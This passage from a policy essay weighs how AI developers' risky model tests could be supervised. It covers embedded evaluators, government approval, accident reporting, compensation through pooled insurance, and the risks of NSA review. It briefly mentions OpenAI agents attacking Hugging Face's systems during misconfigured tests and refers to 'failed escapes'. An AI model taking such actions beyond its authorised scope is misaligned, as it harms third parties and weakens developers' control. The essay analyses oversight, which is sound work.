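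An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company but belongs to another organisation. An auditor typically arrives at intervals to check whether a company has met a standard, whereas an embedded evaluator can watch staff plan a risky test, ask why the network is connected to the internet, and notice that staff are ignoring alarms. An embedded evaluator could have helped with the misconfigured tests of 2026, because the mistakes were visible to anyone who looked in the right place at the right time.

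The arrangement still depends on the company's goodwill. Evaluators will find it hard to be blunt if the company chooses them, decides what they may publish and can end their contracts. People who work alongside a team for years may also come to share its views, which is one reason the US nuclear regulator moves its resident inspectors between plants. Until OpenAI's four outside assessors publish something critical, it will be hard to judge how free they are.

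Amodei's second step needs government help. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law, even if their reasons are good. A public body could set the pace or approve an agreement, and check that nobody cheated.

In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. In December, its leaders suggested that companies should prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed capability threshold. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It repeated this when it objected to the June directive, which it thought met none of those conditions.

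The companies making these proposals have a stake in the outcome. Large companies can bear the expense of auditors, security-cleared staff and a month's delay much more easily than small ones can, so strict rules may protect them from competition. Bengio had the same worry about licences in 2023. But a rule can be good even if it benefits the companies proposing it, and some of these proposals would cost them a lot. A good test is whether a company supports rules that somebody else can enforce against it. Anthropic's call for a power to block releases passes that test, but promises to invite evaluators in fail it if the company can end their access.

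### The five powers compared

| Power | Companies alone | US federal supervision in December 2026 | Bengio's network, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the work | What the company chooses to show | Voluntary access to models; auditors due by 31 December | Laboratories share their work with each other |
| Approve it | The company's managers | No approval needed for tests | Common rules; who approves is left open |
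| Stop it | The company | Export controls, on disputed legal grounds | Left open |
| Learn of accidents | When the company discloses them | Reporting system planned | Sharing among members |
| Compensate victims | Settlement or lawsuit | Settlement or lawsuit | Not covered |

Government supervision of companies works better than leaving them on their own, but the improvement is smaller than the number of new orders and agreements suggests. The government has mostly gained a chance to inspect the companies' work. The new Congress may add to that. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and promised to investigate AI companies. A committee with subpoena power could demand the records of a failed test, which the government can't do under the June framework.

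Approval matters most before a dangerous test begins, but the company still makes that decision alone. Developers run far too many tests for a public body to sensibly approve each one. The body could instead require approval only for tests that combine a very capable model, reduced safeguards and any connection to outside systems. That would cover most of the cases where a mistake could affect a third party's computers.

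**Accident reports** can cover only what a company has noticed. A rule requiring OpenAI to report within an hour of discovery would not have helped Hugging Face, which publicly disclosed the incident before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Reporting rules therefore need to come with monitoring rules, and they should also cover failed escapes.

**Compensation** is the most neglected of the five. The June order expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The main US computer-crime law lets victims sue, but it mostly covers intentional break-ins, and nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to attack Hugging Face. An ordinary negligence claim is possible, though the victim would need records that only the developer has. In Europe, new product-liability rules that apply from 9 December 2026 treat software as a product, but only individuals can claim under them, not companies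 like Hugging Face.

The insurance rules for American nuclear plants are a workable model for dangerous AI tests. Plant operators have to carry insurance, and if an accident costs more than one operator's policy covers, they all contribute to a shared fund. Under a similar rule for AI tests, victims would be paid sooner. Insurers would also have a reason to ask how well a company isolates its tests, and to charge careless companies more.

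Bengio's network has the most blanks in the table, though it does best on the conflict of interest, which the table doesn't measure. The comparison is partly unfair because it sets a three-year-old essay against institutions that exist. But a network that handled systems more dangerous than any company's would need answers to all five questions before it opened, because independence from governments and investors wouldn't help the victims of an accident.

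### Risks on the government's side

Government oversight needs enough reviewers with the right expertise. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, but the government is short of people too. He also wants Congress to check whether CISA has enough staff and money. If six developers each submitted a new model every two months, and each review took 30 days, the 36 reviews a year would keep three full teams busy all year. Gottheimer's bill would let a company release its model if the government missed the deadline. This protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could let dangerous models through. The NSA is also poorly suited to judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon, unless it borrows experts from elsewhere.

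**Political favour** became a more serious worry in 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court as illegal retaliation. The export directive came later. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models* says the dispute had shown signs of easing, and quotes a Pentagon official who welcomed the directive with a jibe about "pre-IPO valuation".

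None of that proves the directive was a punishment. The models were dangerous in the wrong hands, and the government also asked OpenAI to restrict a release the same month, though Anthropic received an order rather than a request. When the criteria are secret, neither officials nor a company that has quarrelled with the government can show whether the company was treated fairly. Published criteria would protect both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the related argument that people shouldn't have to accept AI outputs on faith in institutions when they could have evidence they can verify.

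**Military use** is a risk because the NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. Early access to a model that finds unknown flaws would help it do both, and the agency might prefer to keep some flaws secret for its own use. The June order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but the terms are not public.

The NSA once developed an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows and kept it for its own operations. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it, and the WannaCry attack, which used the exploit, disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. A model like Mythos could produce many such exploits in a few weeks. The framework should therefore require the government to report any flaw it finds during a review to the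 software's maker, with a deadline and very few exceptions.

Allies may lose access to US models. The June directive applied equally to a British hospital and a hostile intelligence service because both were foreign. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, so other countries had little reason to expect it. Ropes & Gray adds that developers outside the United States may be unwilling, or not allowed, to give their models to a US intelligence agency.

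Conner asks whether the secret framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. It evidently didn't in at least one case, since Britain's AISI tested a version of Astra before its release. But Britain is a very close ally and has one of the best testing institutes. A smaller country that depends on American models to protect its power grid has no such institute and no promise of access. It would be safer with a written agreement that guarantees notice before any cut-off and lets its defenders finish repairs already under way.
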